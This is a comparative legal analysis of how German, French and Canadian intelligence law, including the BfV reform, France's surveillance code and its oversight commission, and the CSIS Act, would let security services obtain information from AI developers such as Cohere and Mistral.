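The Interior Ministry does not seem to have expected many orders, since it estimated their cost to the whole economy in the low five figures a year. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, considers that estimate implausible because companies would need lawyers, vetted staff and new technical processes (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, 2026). Bitkom is probably right about the cost, but the ministry would hardly have chosen such a low figure if it had planned to use the orders for regular reports from companies.

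### From subscriber data to content

Under the cabinet's version, the BfV could ask digital services for *subscriber data*, which identify the person behind an account. It would need a "qualified request", with a much stronger justification, for *usage data*, such as when someone used a service, and for the content of that use. Freshfields notes that the rules for cloud services are stricter still, and that requests for passwords have their own conditions.

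For a chatbot company, subscriber data would be a customer's name, email address and payment details. Usage data would include the times of the customer's sessions, and content would be the questions and answers. Bitkom complained that the July draft let the BfV obtain content without protection comparable to the secrecy of telecommunications. It asked for an independent check before each request for content and for such requests to be limited to particularly serious threats, which suggests that the draft provided neither. The qualified requests may have met part of this complaint by August, but Freshfields still listed the treatment of content among the industry's objections.

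The BfV could also order a company to preserve data that will be created in the future. If a suspect used a chatbot that normally deletes conversations after 30 days, such an order could require the company to keep the suspect's future conversations for a limited time. Bitkom wanted the law to state which data these orders cover and for how long, so that they could not become a general duty to store everything.

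### Does a chatbot or an API count as a digital service?

Freshfields reads "digital services" in the broad sense of the EU's Digital Services Act and gives video platforms, blogs, social media, search engines and online games as examples. Bitkom found the term too vague and could not tell whether it covered cloud infrastructure, hosting, or companies that only process data for others.

A public chatbot very probably counts as a digital service. Germany's own Digital Services Act of 2024 bases its definition of that term on the EU concept of an information society service, which a company normally provides for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the user's individual request. A chatbot has all four features. A narrower reading, limited to services that store or transmit what their users publish, would leave more room for doubt, because a chatbot writes its own answers.

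When other companies' software uses a model through an API, the developer often has no contact with the person typing. An API resembles cloud computing because customers rent the use of a model that runs on someone else's machines, so the stricter rules for cloud services might apply. The developer may also be processing the data on a customer's behalf. Bitkom and BDI both wanted the law to protect companies in this position, and Bitkom asked that the BfV approach the customer first wherever possible. Under Bitkom's proposal, if a German insurer built an advice service on a developer's API, the BfV would first ask the insurer for a policyholder's conversations.

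Some developers would have little data to hand over if they received an order. When customers run a Cohere or Mistral model on their own computers, the developer may never receive the customers' questions.

The developer's nationality matters less here than under the BND's rules. The July draft partly applied the *market location principle*, under which a company that offers services in Germany has duties there even without a German office. A chatbot company in San Francisco or Paris could therefore receive the same kind of order as one in Heidelberg. BDI also asked which company in an international group would have to respond to an order, and the merged Cohere would need to know this for its Heidelberg subsidiary.

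### Weights, training logs and research plans

The levels for digital services all describe somebody's use of a service. Model weights are not subscriber data, usage data or the content of a user's session, and training logs and research plans describe the company's own past and planned work. On an ordinary reading, the BfV could not use such an order to obtain any of them from the developer. The same is true of an unreleased model that only the company's own staff use, because a company does not normally provide a service to itself for payment. The BfV could learn what the public version of a model can do from a suspect's conversations with it, but it would usually learn more by testing that version.

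Section 12 of the July draft, which deals with cyberattacks, goes further. According to BDI, it applies to companies that commercially provide computer systems for others to use, if they have a German branch or serve customers in Germany. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers could fit that description. The BfV may ask such a company for technical information about an attack, including malware and log data, and may require a copy of "parts" of a computer system. Bitkom criticised the word "parts" as vague and warned that a copy of a shared cloud system could include the data of customers unconnected to the attack.

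A copied part could also include a model. If hackers broke into a developer's training servers, the logs might show which files they took, how large these were and when the developer created them. The BfV could then infer something about an unreleased model's progress. It would seldom need the weights to trace the attackers, and it should delete data it does not need for the investigation. The July draft made an exception where deletion would take unreasonable effort, and Bitkom wanted the exception removed or narrowed. The exception should rarely cover weights, because their size makes them easy to find. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Scattered training logs would be harder to separate from the other data.

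The BfV might obtain research plans more easily from an AI company's cloud provider than from the company itself, since many companies store their documents, code and messages with one. In an espionage case about an engineer, an order to the provider might cover the engineer's work files, and the secrecy rules would prevent the provider from telling the company. The stricter rules for cloud services would apply, and the BfV would still need a suspected threat. Of all the orders in the reform, this one seems the most likely to give the BfV a company's internal research, although it would produce one person's files and not an overview of the company.

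The July draft also gave the BfV, for the first time, the power to break into computers secretly, with higher hurdles for "private" systems. A laboratory's servers are not private in this sense, so they might have less protection than an engineer's own laptop. Görlitz considers the distinction wrong, because the Constitutional Court protects systems that people use as their own, including for business. The BfV would need a threat within its mandate here too.

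### Secrecy, penalties and access to a court

A company that receives an order must keep it secret from its customers and third parties, even where another law would normally require it to report. It may not retaliate against the customer concerned. According to Freshfields, breaching secrecy can be a criminal offence, and failing to provide the data can lead to an administrative fine. The July draft also allowed penalty payments of up to €1 million to force a company to comply, and a full or partial ban on its operations. A ban would be far worse for a developer than the payment, since it could cut off every customer of a hosted model. Bitkom wanted the ban deleted or limited to repeated, deliberate and serious violations.

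The staff who handle orders may need security vetting. BDI accepted the principle but complained that the draft did not fit well with employee data protection or works councils' rights. It saw particular difficulty for staff with more than one nationality, which could affect AI companies that recruit internationally.

The BfV is responsible for checking that an order is legal, and Bitkom welcomed the fact that companies would not have to do this. But the July draft also barred court challenges to certain requests until the BfV had informed the person under investigation, which might take years. A developer that thought an order for its training logs was unlawful could therefore have had no timely way to challenge it in court. Bitkom proposed giving companies an immediate right to challenge orders, or at least a right to refer them to the Independent Control Council.

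### The objections and the government's answers

The industry associations did not oppose the reform as such. Bitkom welcomed the stronger role of the Control Council and the absence of any general duty to weaken encryption. When the cabinet adopted the bill, Bitkom board member Susanne Dehmel accepted that the services needed to become more effective but insisted on proportionality. BDI supported the aim of protecting industry from espionage and mainly asked for clearer duties. Both associations wanted rules on how long the services may keep company data and whom they may give it to, as well as a procedure for cases in which German secrecy rules conflict with EU data protection law.

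They also shared a concern about the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the civilian agency to which companies report cyber incidents. The July draft required the BSI to pass certain information to the BND, including how software vulnerabilities work, according to the explanatory notes. Bitkom feared that companies would report less if an intelligence service might exploit what they disclosed. An AI developer that found a serious weakness in its own systems would have the same reason to hesitate to report it, so the provision could leave the government with less information than before.

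Görlitz has a more basic objection to the disclosure orders. The July draft did not classify them as intelligence methods, so the safeguards for such methods did not apply, including those for the core of private life and for people bound to professional secrecy. The draft also set looser conditions for passing on data obtained through an order. Görlitz wanted the orders moved into the stricter part of the Act, as in Bavaria. For an AI company, the rules on passing data on may matter most, because they help determine whether other authorities receive what the BfV learns from an order.

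The Bundesregierung has mostly answered by pointing to the threat, and its *Intelligence services legislation to be reformed* presents the powers as an adjustment to a worsening security situation. This is an argument for disclosure orders, but it leaves unclear what counts as a digital service and how much of a system the BfV may copy. The coalition's late amendments improved the protection of professional secrecy and limited the BfV's use of the federal police's cameras to particular installations. The changes that Leisegang and Biselli singled out did not include a clearer definition of digital services or a right for companies to challenge an order.

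## France: a surveillance law that lists economic and scientific interests among its purposes

French intelligence services may intercept calls, hack computers and plant microphones to gather information about "the major economic, industrial and scientific interests of France", a purpose that German law does not give the BfV. Mistral is plausibly one of those interests, so a French service can connect an AI developer to its mandate much more easily than a German one can. It is less certain that the service may then follow the developer's own research.

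The DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, answers to the interior minister, and the DGSE, its foreign intelligence service, answers to the minister for the armed forces. Before either uses a covert technique in France, an independent commission, the CNCTR, gives an opinion and the Prime Minister decides whether to allow it.

### The law of 24 July 2015

The economic purpose in French surveillance law dates back to at least 1991, well before today's AI companies. Jean-Marie Delarue, who chaired the CNCTR's predecessor in 2014 and 2015, says in an interview for the CNCTR's anniversary volume (2025) that nobody checked the services' telephone taps until about 1990. In 1990, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France over judicial wiretaps, and Parliament responded with a law of 10 July 1991. The law made the secrecy of telephone calls the rule and listed exceptions, including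 one to safeguard the essential elements of France's scientific and economic potential.

The services went on to adopt techniques that the 1991 law did not mention. In 2013 a National Assembly inquiry proposed a new law to put their missions on a legal footing, extend their means and regulate what they did. The law of 24 July 2015 largely followed this plan. Article L811-3 of the Internal Security Code now lists seven purposes:

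1. national independence, territorial integrity and national defence;
2. major foreign policy interests, France's European and international commitments, and the prevention of any foreign interference;
3. major economic, industrial and scientific interests;
4. the prevention of terrorism;
5. the prevention of attacks on the republican form of government, of the revival of banned groups, and of collective violence that could seriously harm public peace;
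6. the prevention of organised crime;
7. the prevention of the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

Unlike the last four purposes, which are all to prevent some danger, the economic purpose refers only to interests. The article also lets the services collect information for the "defence and promotion" of these interests, whereas the 1991 law covered only safeguarding them. On its face, the article therefore allows a service to cite the economic purpose even when nobody is threatening those interests.

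Delarue, one of the sharper critics of the 2015 law, argues that it started from the needs of surveillance and made surveillance easier, whereas the 1991 law had started from a freedom. He told the Prime Minister that he did not want to sit on the new commission. The parliamentary majority saw the 2015 law as the first general legal framework for techniques that previously had none. Both descriptions are fair, because the law authorised hidden practices and so brought them under control.

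Parliament has continued to extend surveillance. In May 2026 the National Assembly adopted an anti-fraud bill that allows administrative surveillance of people suspected of fraud, according to Intelligence Online's *Les fraudeurs fiscaux pourront désormais être surveillés par les services* (2026). A French government that wanted to add dangerous AI models to the law's list of purposes would probably meet less resistance in principle than a German one.

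### Protecting a developer from foreign spies

The least controversial use of the economic purpose is to protect a French company from a foreign state or competitor. The 2014 decree that created the DGSI requires the agency to help prevent acts that harm the country's economic, industrial or scientific potential. *La transformation du renseignement français face aux ruptures du monde* (Jacques, 2025), a report for Parliament's intelligence delegation, lists repeated attacks on economic security among the "classic" threats France still faces.

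Much of this work is done openly. The DGSI briefs companies on espionage and publishes anonymised accounts of real cases. Among the other services, the DRSD protects defence contractors, the customs service DNRED tracks goods and Tracfin tracks money. An AI developer might deal with all of them if it sold models to the armed forces, imported restricted chips and had foreign investors.

The DGSI can learn a good deal from this cooperation. A company that fears a theft has a reason to explain which files matter most, and an officer who visits regularly will get to know its projects. But the company decides what to disclose, and it has less reason to mention a dangerous test result than a suspicious visitor.

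Once the DGSI suspects a particular person, it can use covert techniques. For example, if it suspected an engineer in Paris of copying model weights for a foreign service, it could cite both foreign interference and the economic purpose to intercept the engineer's messages. The Code also permits interception of people close to a suspect if there are serious reasons to believe they can provide information relevant to the purpose. Several of the engineer's colleagues might meet that condition. The CNCTR considered intercepting people close to a suspect sensitive enough to publish a study of the practice in 2023.

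The government also wants to learn earlier when specialists leave for foreign employers. According to the Sénat's *Actualisation de la programmation militaire* (2026), a summary by its law committee, a bill of April 2026 requires some people who have worked in restricted research zones to declare paid work for a foreign entity in advance. The minister can object if the move risks passing on critical skills. The measure targets fields where expertise could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or commit terrorism, and the committee expected it to affect only 2,000 to 4,000 people. It would apply to an AI researcher only if they had worked in such a zone, and even then the government would learn about their next job but very little about the model they had worked on.

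### Learning what the developer itself is doing

The second reading of the economic purpose would let a service collect information on a French developer because the developer is important. Article L811-2 offers some support for this reading, since it has the services gather information for the government on strategic issues as well as threats, and help it understand and anticipate those issues. Jacques's report lists AI among the technological breaks that France must anticipate to avoid falling behind. Whether France's best developer is six months or two years behind the American leaders is clearly a strategic question, and on a literal reading the answer is information relating to a major scientific interest.

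The main obstacle is a decision of 23 July 2015 by the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they take effect. The Council held that the use of these techniques belongs to *administrative police*, the branch of French public law that prevents harm rather than investigates crimes after the event. The techniques may therefore be used only to preserve public order and prevent offences. Keeping the government informed about a company's lawful research serves neither aim, so under this reasoning the word "promotion" can have little effect.

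The Council also found the economic purpose precise enough because the legislature had defined the first four purposes by reference to interests that the Penal Code already protects, including the essential elements of France's scientific and economic potential. The Code uses that phrase in its law on treason and espionage. This favours the protective reading, although the Council did not expressly rule out the other one.

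A request about a company's ordinary research would also fail the Code's more practical tests, which require any intrusion to be justified by threats, risks or issues connected with a listed interest, and to be proportionate to the reasons given. The government could ask the company for the information, and hacking its laboratory before doing so would be hard to justify. The state already has a stake in Mistral through Bpifrance, and France has a separate institute for evaluating AI models.

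The two readings overlap when the company's interests and France's diverge. The Code protects the interests "of France", which are not necessarily those of its companies. Suppose the founders of a French developer were secretly negotiating to move its research team and unreleased model to another country. They might be acting legally and in their shareholders' interest, while the government saw a threat to a major scientific interest of France. The DGSI could then argue that it was watching the founders to protect French technology, and it would need to know how good the model was to judge what France stood to lose. This seems the most plausible route to covert surveillance of a French AI company, but it depends on a particular event and would not support regular monitoring.

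The CNCTR has presumably had to decide when surveillance protects economic interests and when it merely satisfies curiosity, but its doctrine is classified. It publishes the parts it considers safe to release in studies on subjects such as violent extremism, organised crime, protected professions and proportionality. None of the studies listed in the anniversary volume is devoted to the economic purpose, so a French AI company has to infer the limits of that purpose from the statute and the Council's decision.

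### Protection by place instead of nationality

Inside France, the techniques in the Code apply to French and foreign people on the same conditions, so a French developer and the Paris office of an American one have the same protection from the DGSI. France has no equivalent of the German rule that stops the BND from collecting the data of domestic companies.

The Code gives extra protection to members of parliament, judges, lawyers and journalists, but not to AI researchers. A service may not target people in these four professions because of their professional activity, and the full CNCTR examines any request that concerns one of them.

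French law may protect companies somewhat less than their staff. Article L801-1 guarantees respect for private life, including correspondence, personal data and the home, and the proportionality test weighs the intrusion into private life against the reasons for it. France's highest civil court held in 2016 that only human beings can complain of an invasion of private life, although companies have rights over their premises and correspondence. Under the proportionality test, copying an engineer's phone is a much more serious intrusion than copying a training log that mentions nobody, even if the log is worth far more to the company than the phone's contents.

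Different rules apply to communications sent or received abroad, which the DGSE intercepts in bulk. The Constitutional Council struck down the first version in 2015 because Parliament had not itself defined how the services could use, keep and destroy the data. Parliament passed a replacement on 30 November that year, which lets the Prime Minister authorise the use of intercepted communications for a whole geographical area, organisation or group of people, so a request need not name each individual.

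The main protection depends on a technical identifier, such as a French telephone number or an internet address that the service can link to France. The DGSE may not use the international rules to watch a person communicating from France with such an identifier. Once that person leaves France, the ban no longer applies if the services were already intercepting them or have identified them as a threat. The DGSE must in principle destroy at once any intercepted exchange between two French identifiers. In 2018 Parliament weakened these rules by letting the services obtain a separate authorisation to use the international traffic of identifiers in France.

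A French engineer at Mistral who works in London and uses a British telephone may therefore be easier to watch than a British colleague in Paris with a French one. Mistral's incorporation in France does not protect the engineer in London. The BND's rules would protect a German engineer in the same position.

Outside oversight of the DGSE's collection has long been difficult. Delarue recalls that his commission could check the output of the algorithms that separated foreign from domestic data, but not the algorithms themselves. Checking the algorithms was technically difficult, and the DGSE also considered it inappropriate. Intelligence Online's *Surveillance des communications internationales* (2026) reports that the DGSE has now equipped the CNCTR with tools for its oversight. This is an improvement, though the commission relies on the service it oversees for those tools.

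### How a request is decided

To intercept the suspected engineer's messages, the DGSI has to make a written request that states the technique, purpose, reasons, duration and the people or places concerned. The interior minister or a delegate submits the request to the Prime Minister, and the CNCTR gives an opinion. The CNCTR consists of four members of parliament, four judges from the country's two highest courts and a technical expert.

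One of the judges can give an opinion on a simple case alone, within 24 hours, while a panel has 72 hours for a harder one. If the deadline passes without an opinion, the law generally treats it as given. The Prime Minister can then authorise most techniques for up to four months and may renew the authorisation. A separate office under the Prime Minister, the Groupement interministériel de contrôle (GIC), carries out the telephone and internet taps, so the DGSI doesn't deal with the operators directly.

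The Prime Minister may authorise a technique against the CNCTR's advice. Since 2021, the CNCTR's chair must then refer the case immediately to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which has 24 hours to rule. The service must wait for the ruling unless the Prime Minister orders immediate action in a justified emergency. A binding decision matters because Delarue's commission twice reported that interceptions were unlawful, and both times the services continued on the instructions of the Prime Minister of the day.

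According to Assemblée nationale records, the CNCTR also checks what the services do afterwards by inspecting documents and visiting their premises. It has no access to information from foreign services. If it finds something unlawful, it can recommend that the Prime Minister stop the surveillance and destroy the results. If the recommendation has no effect, it can go to the Council of State.

A company that suspects surveillance can ask the CNCTR to check and then take its case to the Council of State. Specially cleared judges read the secret file and may cancel an authorisation or order the service to destroy data. If they find nothing wrong, they don't say whether any surveillance took place. This is better for companies than the German July draft, which delayed some court challenges for years, but a French developer would have to suspect surveillance before it could complain.

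### Computers and private premises

Interception shows what people at a laboratory tell each other, but to read a training log or copy an unreleased model, a service would usually have to break into a computer. The Code calls this *recueil de données informatiques* (computer data collection), allows it only if no other lawful method can obtain the information, and limits each authorisation to two months. If officers need to enter private premises to install a device, the request also needs special reasons, the CNCTR must give an express opinion, and the authorisation lasts at most 30 days.

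These rules suit an espionage case, in which the DGSI could copy the suspected engineer's laptop and find out which files had been taken. The rules are poorly suited to regular observation of a company, because officers would have to show every two months that hacking was still the only way to learn what they needed.

Services may keep computer data for 120 days, compared with 30 days for intercepted messages, and they may write up useful parts and keep those notes for as long as the notes are indispensable. Since 2021 they may also extract information relevant to any of the law's seven purposes, not just the purpose of the original request. If the engineer's laptop contained test results for an unreleased model, the DGSI could argue that they concerned a major scientific interest and record them for that purpose. This is the French rule most likely to let a service lawfully keep knowledge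 about a developer it was not investigating.

The Code also lets the services demand *connection data*, roughly what German law calls traffic data, from telecommunications and internet companies, including hosting companies. The Constitutional Council has held that this power does not cover the content of communications. Under this power, a French chatbot provider that counted as a hosting company might have to identify a user, but it would not have to hand over its research plans.

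### How often the services use these powers

The services had about 24,300 people under surveillance in 2024, according to Theatrum Belli's *La transformation du renseignement face aux ruptures du monde*, a summary of the parliamentary delegation's report. The figure for 2025 appears to be about 25,300, based on the headline of an opinion piece, *25 300 surveillés ou la République Française qui ne croit plus assez* (Katz, 2026). This is consistent with subtracting the totals for earlier years from the ten-year total implied by the CNCTR's average of 22,571 people a year.

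Over those ten years the services made 835,744 requests, or about 230 a day. The CNCTR gave an unfavourable opinion on 7,375 of them, just under 1%. The rate has fallen over time:

| Year | Unfavourable opinions | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,330 | 2% |
| 2018 | 622 | 0.8% |
| 2020 | 340 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 974 | 1.1% |
| 2024 | 803 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 447 | 0.4% |

A low refusal rate alone does not show that the control is weak. Delarue says that his own commission rejected fewer than 2% of requests because it preferred to ask for more explanation, and that the services learned from its answers what would pass. The CNCTR also asks for more information, and it counts those queries separately. But Delarue also knew that the police drafted their requests centrally to win approval. With 22 staff in 2025, the CNCTR has little time to test the facts behind each request before the deadline.

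Terrorism accounted for 39.3% of requests in 2024 and for 30% of the people under surveillance, according to Protothema's *More suspects under surveillance in France for terrorism than for organised crime*. The remaining 60.7% of requests covered the economic purpose and five others, including organised crime and foreign interference. Even an exact economic share would not show how often the services looked into French companies, because a request about a foreign spy at a laboratory can fall under the same purpose as one about the laboratory's managers.

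Hacking has grown much faster than surveillance as a whole. The CNCTR's *Annual Report* (2025) found that computer data collection had more than doubled in five years. Hessoun (2026), in *Renseignement français*, put the rise at 136% in four years. Encryption probably explains much of this growth. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026) reported that targets in every field now use encrypted messaging, including those who attack France's economic interests. Parliament refused in 2025 to give the services access to encrypted messages, so they have more reason to read them on the device.

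The growth makes it more likely that the government will obtain a developer's internal files through an espionage investigation, and it makes the CNCTR's work harder. The GIC stores the results of telephone taps centrally, where the commission can inspect them, but the services have often stored hacked data on their own systems. The commission asked for hacked data to be stored centrally too, and the project was on schedule in July 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Le gendarme des interceptions marque à la culotte le "hacking" des services* (2026).

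### The "algorithm"

All the techniques described so far start from a person, place or organisation. The 2015 law also introduced a technique, which officials call the *algorithm*, to find suspects the services do not yet know. It automatically scans connection data on operators' networks for patterns of behaviour that might be a faint sign of a threat.

The GIC operates each algorithm, and the services don't see the data passing through it. If a pattern produces an alert, a service must request a separate authorisation to learn the identity behind it, and the CNCTR gives another opinion. The Sénat committee quotes the CNCTR's view that this is neither mass surveillance nor an automatic process. Delarue was more sceptical, arguing that the algorithms are hard to inspect or change and that the 2015 law provided no real control over them.

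Parliament first allowed the technique as an experiment against terrorism. In 2021 it made the technique permanent and let the algorithms process URLs, the full addresses of web pages. A URL can reveal both which site someone is visiting and what they are reading there, so it combines connection data with content. A law of 25 July 2024 extended the technique to foreign interference and threats to national defence, until 1 July 2028. The government has never added the economic purpose.

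In 2025 Parliament tried to extend the algorithm to organised crime through a law on drug trafficking. The Constitutional Council struck out that extension on 12 June. It also struck down the existing use of URLs, which it had not reviewed in 2021, because the safeguards were too weak for large-scale analysis of data that could reveal the content of communications. Six algorithms were in service in June 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026).

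The government responded with the military programming bill of April 2026, which also covers researchers leaving for foreign employers. The bill would restore the use of URLs in three situations: when the page concerns a listed threat, when there are serious reasons to think someone is using the page for such a threat, or when its technical features reveal a targeted threat such as a known method of cyberattack. It would also allow algorithms to be used against the most serious organised crime until 1 July 2029.

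In return, the CNCTR would have 30 days to examine a new algorithm, or 45 if it used URLs, up from 72 hours. If it gave no opinion in time, the service would have to wait for the Council of State. The commission would also gain permanent and direct access to the data that the algorithms process. Opponents of the bill in the Assemblée nationale called the new safeguards cosmetic. That seems too harsh a description of the longer time limits, since 72 hours is very short for examining complex software. But the bill does not separate the revealing parts of a URL from the rest, which the parliamentary delegation considered technically impracticable to do.

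The bill became *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) ten days after the Constitutional Council ruled on it. The terms above are those the Sénat committee examined in May. The algorithm's present scope depends on whether Parliament changed them in the final text and how the Council ruled on them.

An algorithm could help a French AI developer by detecting the traffic of a foreign hacking group as it prepared to steal model weights. The foreign-interference purpose already covers such a search. The alert would point to the attackers' connections, but the DGSI would still have to ask the company what the attackers were trying to steal.

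## Canada: a statute that names domestic corporations as off limits for foreign intelligence

Unlike French law, Canadian law expressly protects domestic companies from foreign intelligence collection. This protection depends simply on where a company is incorporated. The restriction binds both CSIS, the security intelligence service, and CSE, the signals intelligence agency. But it does not apply when CSIS is using its other mandate, to investigate threats to national security.

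### The two mandates of CSIS

Under Section 12 of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (1985), CSIS collects information on activities that it has reasonable grounds to suspect of being threats to the security of Canada. Section 2 defines four kinds of threat:

- espionage or sabotage that is against Canada or harms its interests;
- foreign-influenced activities that harm Canada's interests and are secret, deceptive or threatening to someone;
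- serious violence for a political, religious or ideological aim;
- covert unlawful acts to undermine the constitutional system, or activities meant to overthrow it by violence.

Lawful advocacy, protest and dissent do not count unless they accompany one of these activities.

Reasonable suspicion is a fairly low standard, and CSIS needs the stronger "reasonable grounds to believe" to apply for a warrant. But Section 12 also limits collection to what is "strictly necessary". The Federal Court applied this limit in *X (Re)* (2016), ruling that CSIS had unlawfully kept data about people who had no connection to a threat.

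Section 12 makes no exception for Canadians. If CSIS suspected an engineer at Cohere of copying model weights for a foreign state, it could investigate the engineer and any managers it suspected of helping. Like the BfV, CSIS could not start an investigation just because a model was unusually capable or dangerous, because all four threats are things people do.

Section 16 lets CSIS help the defence minister or the foreign minister collect information, within Canada, about the "capabilities, intentions or activities" of foreign states and foreign persons, even when there is no threat. The requesting minister must ask personally and in writing, and the public safety minister must consent in the same way. The Federal Court has said that this mandate covers political, economic and commercial information that could benefit Canada. *The limits of intelligence collection*, in *Canadian Lawyer*,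 describes the mandate's goal as informing policy rather than countering threats. Either minister could therefore ask CSIS to find out from a foreign laboratory's staff in Canada how close the laboratory is to its next model, as long as the question relates to defence or international affairs.

The minister can't make the same request about a Canadian laboratory. Section 16(1)(b) excludes citizens, permanent residents and, in subparagraph (iii), "a corporation incorporated by or under an Act of Parliament" or of a provincial legislature. Section 16(2) adds that the help CSIS gives "shall not be directed at any person referred to" in that list, so CSIS can't target a Canadian company in the collection either.

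### What incorporation decides

Cohere is a Canadian corporation, so Section 16 protects it no matter who owns its shares. The government's investment terms have the side effect of preserving this protection.

A foreign developer's subsidiary has the same protection if it is incorporated in Canada. The foreign parent does not, and neither does a Toronto office that the parent runs as a branch rather than a separate company. German courts look at where a company is actually managed, but in Canada an American developer could protect its local business from Section 16 by incorporating a subsidiary in Ontario. CSIS could still target the parent's communications in Canada and read whatever the subsidiary wrote to it.

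The statute protects foreign employees less than it protects their employer. An engineer who works at Cohere on a temporary permit is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so a minister may request intelligence on that engineer's activities, including training a model. But if the real purpose was to learn about Cohere's model, a judge would probably treat the collection as directed at Cohere and refuse the warrant. If the minister instead wanted to know about the engineer's contacts with a foreign government, CSIS could intercept the engineer's messages and might learn about the model by accident.

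### The 2012 ruling on naming Canadians

CSIS tested the limits of Section 16(2) in *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act (Re)*, a 2012 Federal Court case. A minister had asked for intelligence about a foreign target, and CSIS applied for warrants that also named a Canadian whose communications it wanted to intercept. The public version of the judgment conceals whether the Canadian was a citizen, a permanent resident or a corporation.

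CSIS argued that Section 16(2) restricted only the minister's request and that, since the request concerned a foreign target, the warrant could name a Canadian as a source of information about that target. Justice Mactavish disagreed and held that the court had no power under Section 16 to authorise the intentional interception of a Canadian's communications.

She gave three main reasons. The French text uses the verb *viser* ("to aim at"), which supports a ban on intercepting Canadians directly. CSIS's reading would have left Section 16(2) with almost no effect, since nearly any request can be worded to focus on a foreign target. In 1983, a special Senate committee had recommended changes to the original bill because it feared that CSIS would use its foreign intelligence mandate to investigate Canadians.

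The ruling left incidental interception lawful. If a minister asked about a foreign government's AI plans and that government was negotiating with Cohere, CSIS could intercept the foreign officials' communications and read Cohere's emails to them. It could not tap Cohere's own accounts to get the rest of the correspondence.

### The "within Canada" cases

A second line of cases concerned where CSIS may collect foreign intelligence. Section 16 allows it to assist ministers only "within Canada", but a foreign diplomat in Ottawa might keep email on a server in another country. An AI company's foreign employees probably keep their work files on such servers too.

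In *X (Re)* (2018), CSIS asked the Federal Court for a warrant that would apply outside Canada, after a minister had requested information on a foreign state. The Attorney General argued that modern technology had made a strict reading of Section 16 unworkable. Justice Noël refused the warrant, holding that "within Canada" in Section 16 means only in Canada. Parliament had given CSIS explicit powers abroad for its threat investigations in 2015 but had not changed Section 16. He also found that the limit served to protect Canada's relations with other states, and that Parliament had given CSE the task of collecting foreign signals abroad. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal because the evidence was insufficient to decide the question.

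Two rulings followed in 2020. Craig Forcese, a Canadian national security law scholar, summarises both in *"Within Canada" in s 16 CSIS Act (foreign intelligence)* (2021). In the first, CSIS asked whether it could keep intercepting a foreign person's communications while that person travelled abroad. Its practice had been to stop as soon as it learned that the person had left Canada. Justice O'Reilly allowed the interceptions because CSIS would carry them out inside Canada. The Federal Court also repeated that Section 16 covers only foreign entities and rules out targeting Canadians.

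CSIS lost the second case. It had returned with more evidence and asked to collect, from within Canada, information on foreign persons working in Canada that might be stored abroad. The Attorney General argued that Section 16 limited only the place from which CSIS acted. In the Federal Court's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act (Re)* (2020), Justice Gleeson ruled that all significant collection activity had to occur in Canada, though minor steps could take place abroad. The evidence showed that the proposed method would operate in identifiable countries and violate their laws or international law, creating the diplomatic risk that Parliament had wanted to avoid. The judgment's citation is dated 2021 because the official law reports printed it that year.

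Parliament then changed the rule through Bill C-70, the *Countering Foreign Interference Act*, which became law on 20 June 2024. The new Section 16(1.1) lets CSIS, from within Canada, collect information stored abroad if it directs its assistance at a person or thing in Canada or at someone who has left Canada temporarily. A judge may now authorise this regardless of foreign law.

Parliament did not change the exclusion of Canadian corporations. CSIS explains in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the CSIS Act* that foreign intelligence collection can still target only non-Canadians in Canada. Parliament was evidently willing to overrule the court when the court's interpretation of the law hindered collection, so its silence on the 2012 ruling suggests that it accepts the protection of Canadian companies.

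### Warrants and production orders

CSIS needs a warrant under Section 21 to intercept messages or enter premises. It must first consult the deputy minister of public safety and obtain the minister's approval, then persuade a designated judge of the Federal Court in a private hearing. Its affidavit must set out the facts, the type of information sought and the target's identity, if known. It must also explain why other methods have failed or are unlikely to work, or why the matter is too urgent or important to rely on them.

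Most CSIS warrants can last up to a year, compared with four months for most French authorisations. A year would be long enough to follow a model's training from start to finish, but each warrant has to serve the investigation of a threat or a valid Section 16 request. Judges can also order others to help CSIS carry out a warrant. In an espionage case, for example, a developer's cloud provider might have to give CSIS access to a suspect's files.

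Bill C-70 added a simpler warrant for obtaining information in a single attempt. The warrant lasts up to 120 days, and CSIS does not have to explain why other methods would not work. Such a warrant would suit copying a suspected engineer's laptop once.

The bill's most important addition for learning about an AI developer is the production order, which lets a judge require any person or entity to disclose any information, record or document in any form. The judge needs reasonable grounds to believe that the recipient holds the information and that it will assist a threat investigation or a Section 16 task. The law firm McInnes Cooper (2024) compares this standard to "probable cause" in the United States.

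Unlike a German order for customer data, a production order could cover a developer's training logs, test results or even model weights, as long as they would help an investigation. After a theft, a judge might readily order Cohere to produce a list of the stolen files and a description of the model they belonged to, but an order for the plans of its next model would be much harder to justify.

Section 16 could also lead to an order against a Canadian company that only holds information about a foreign target, such as Cohere's records of how a foreign ministry had used its model. If CSIS wanted the company's own research, the order would probably count as directed at the company, and Section 16(2) would forbid it.

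A company that objects to an order has 14 days to give notice, and then does not have to produce anything until a judge decides. The judge can revoke or change the order if it is unreasonable or covers privileged or otherwise protected information. This is a stronger right than the German July draft gave companies. CSIS can meanwhile obtain a preservation order, which bars the recipient from deleting records for 90 days.

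Section 20.6 confirms that CSIS can also request information without an order, and Section 20.7 protects a company that agrees from lawsuits and prosecution. But CSIS must be able to collect the information under Section 12 or 16, so the company's consent does not widen the mandate. If Cohere offered monthly reports on its unreleased models, CSIS would still have to connect them to a suspected threat and show that collecting them was strictly necessary. These sections therefore give even a willing company no clear way to keep CSIS regularly informed.

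### Datasets

After the 2016 ruling on data retention, Parliament created separate rules for large collections of personal information that are relevant to CSIS's work but that the agency could not collect or keep under its ordinary mandates. The Act calls them *datasets*. Users' conversations with a chatbot would be a dataset, but a training log with no personal information is not.

If most of the users were Canadians or people in Canada, CSIS could collect the conversations only if they belonged to a class that the minister had authorised and the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official, had approved. It would then have up to 180 days to evaluate them and apply to a judge for permission to keep them for up to five years. It could search them during the evaluation only in an emergency and with the Commissioner's approval.

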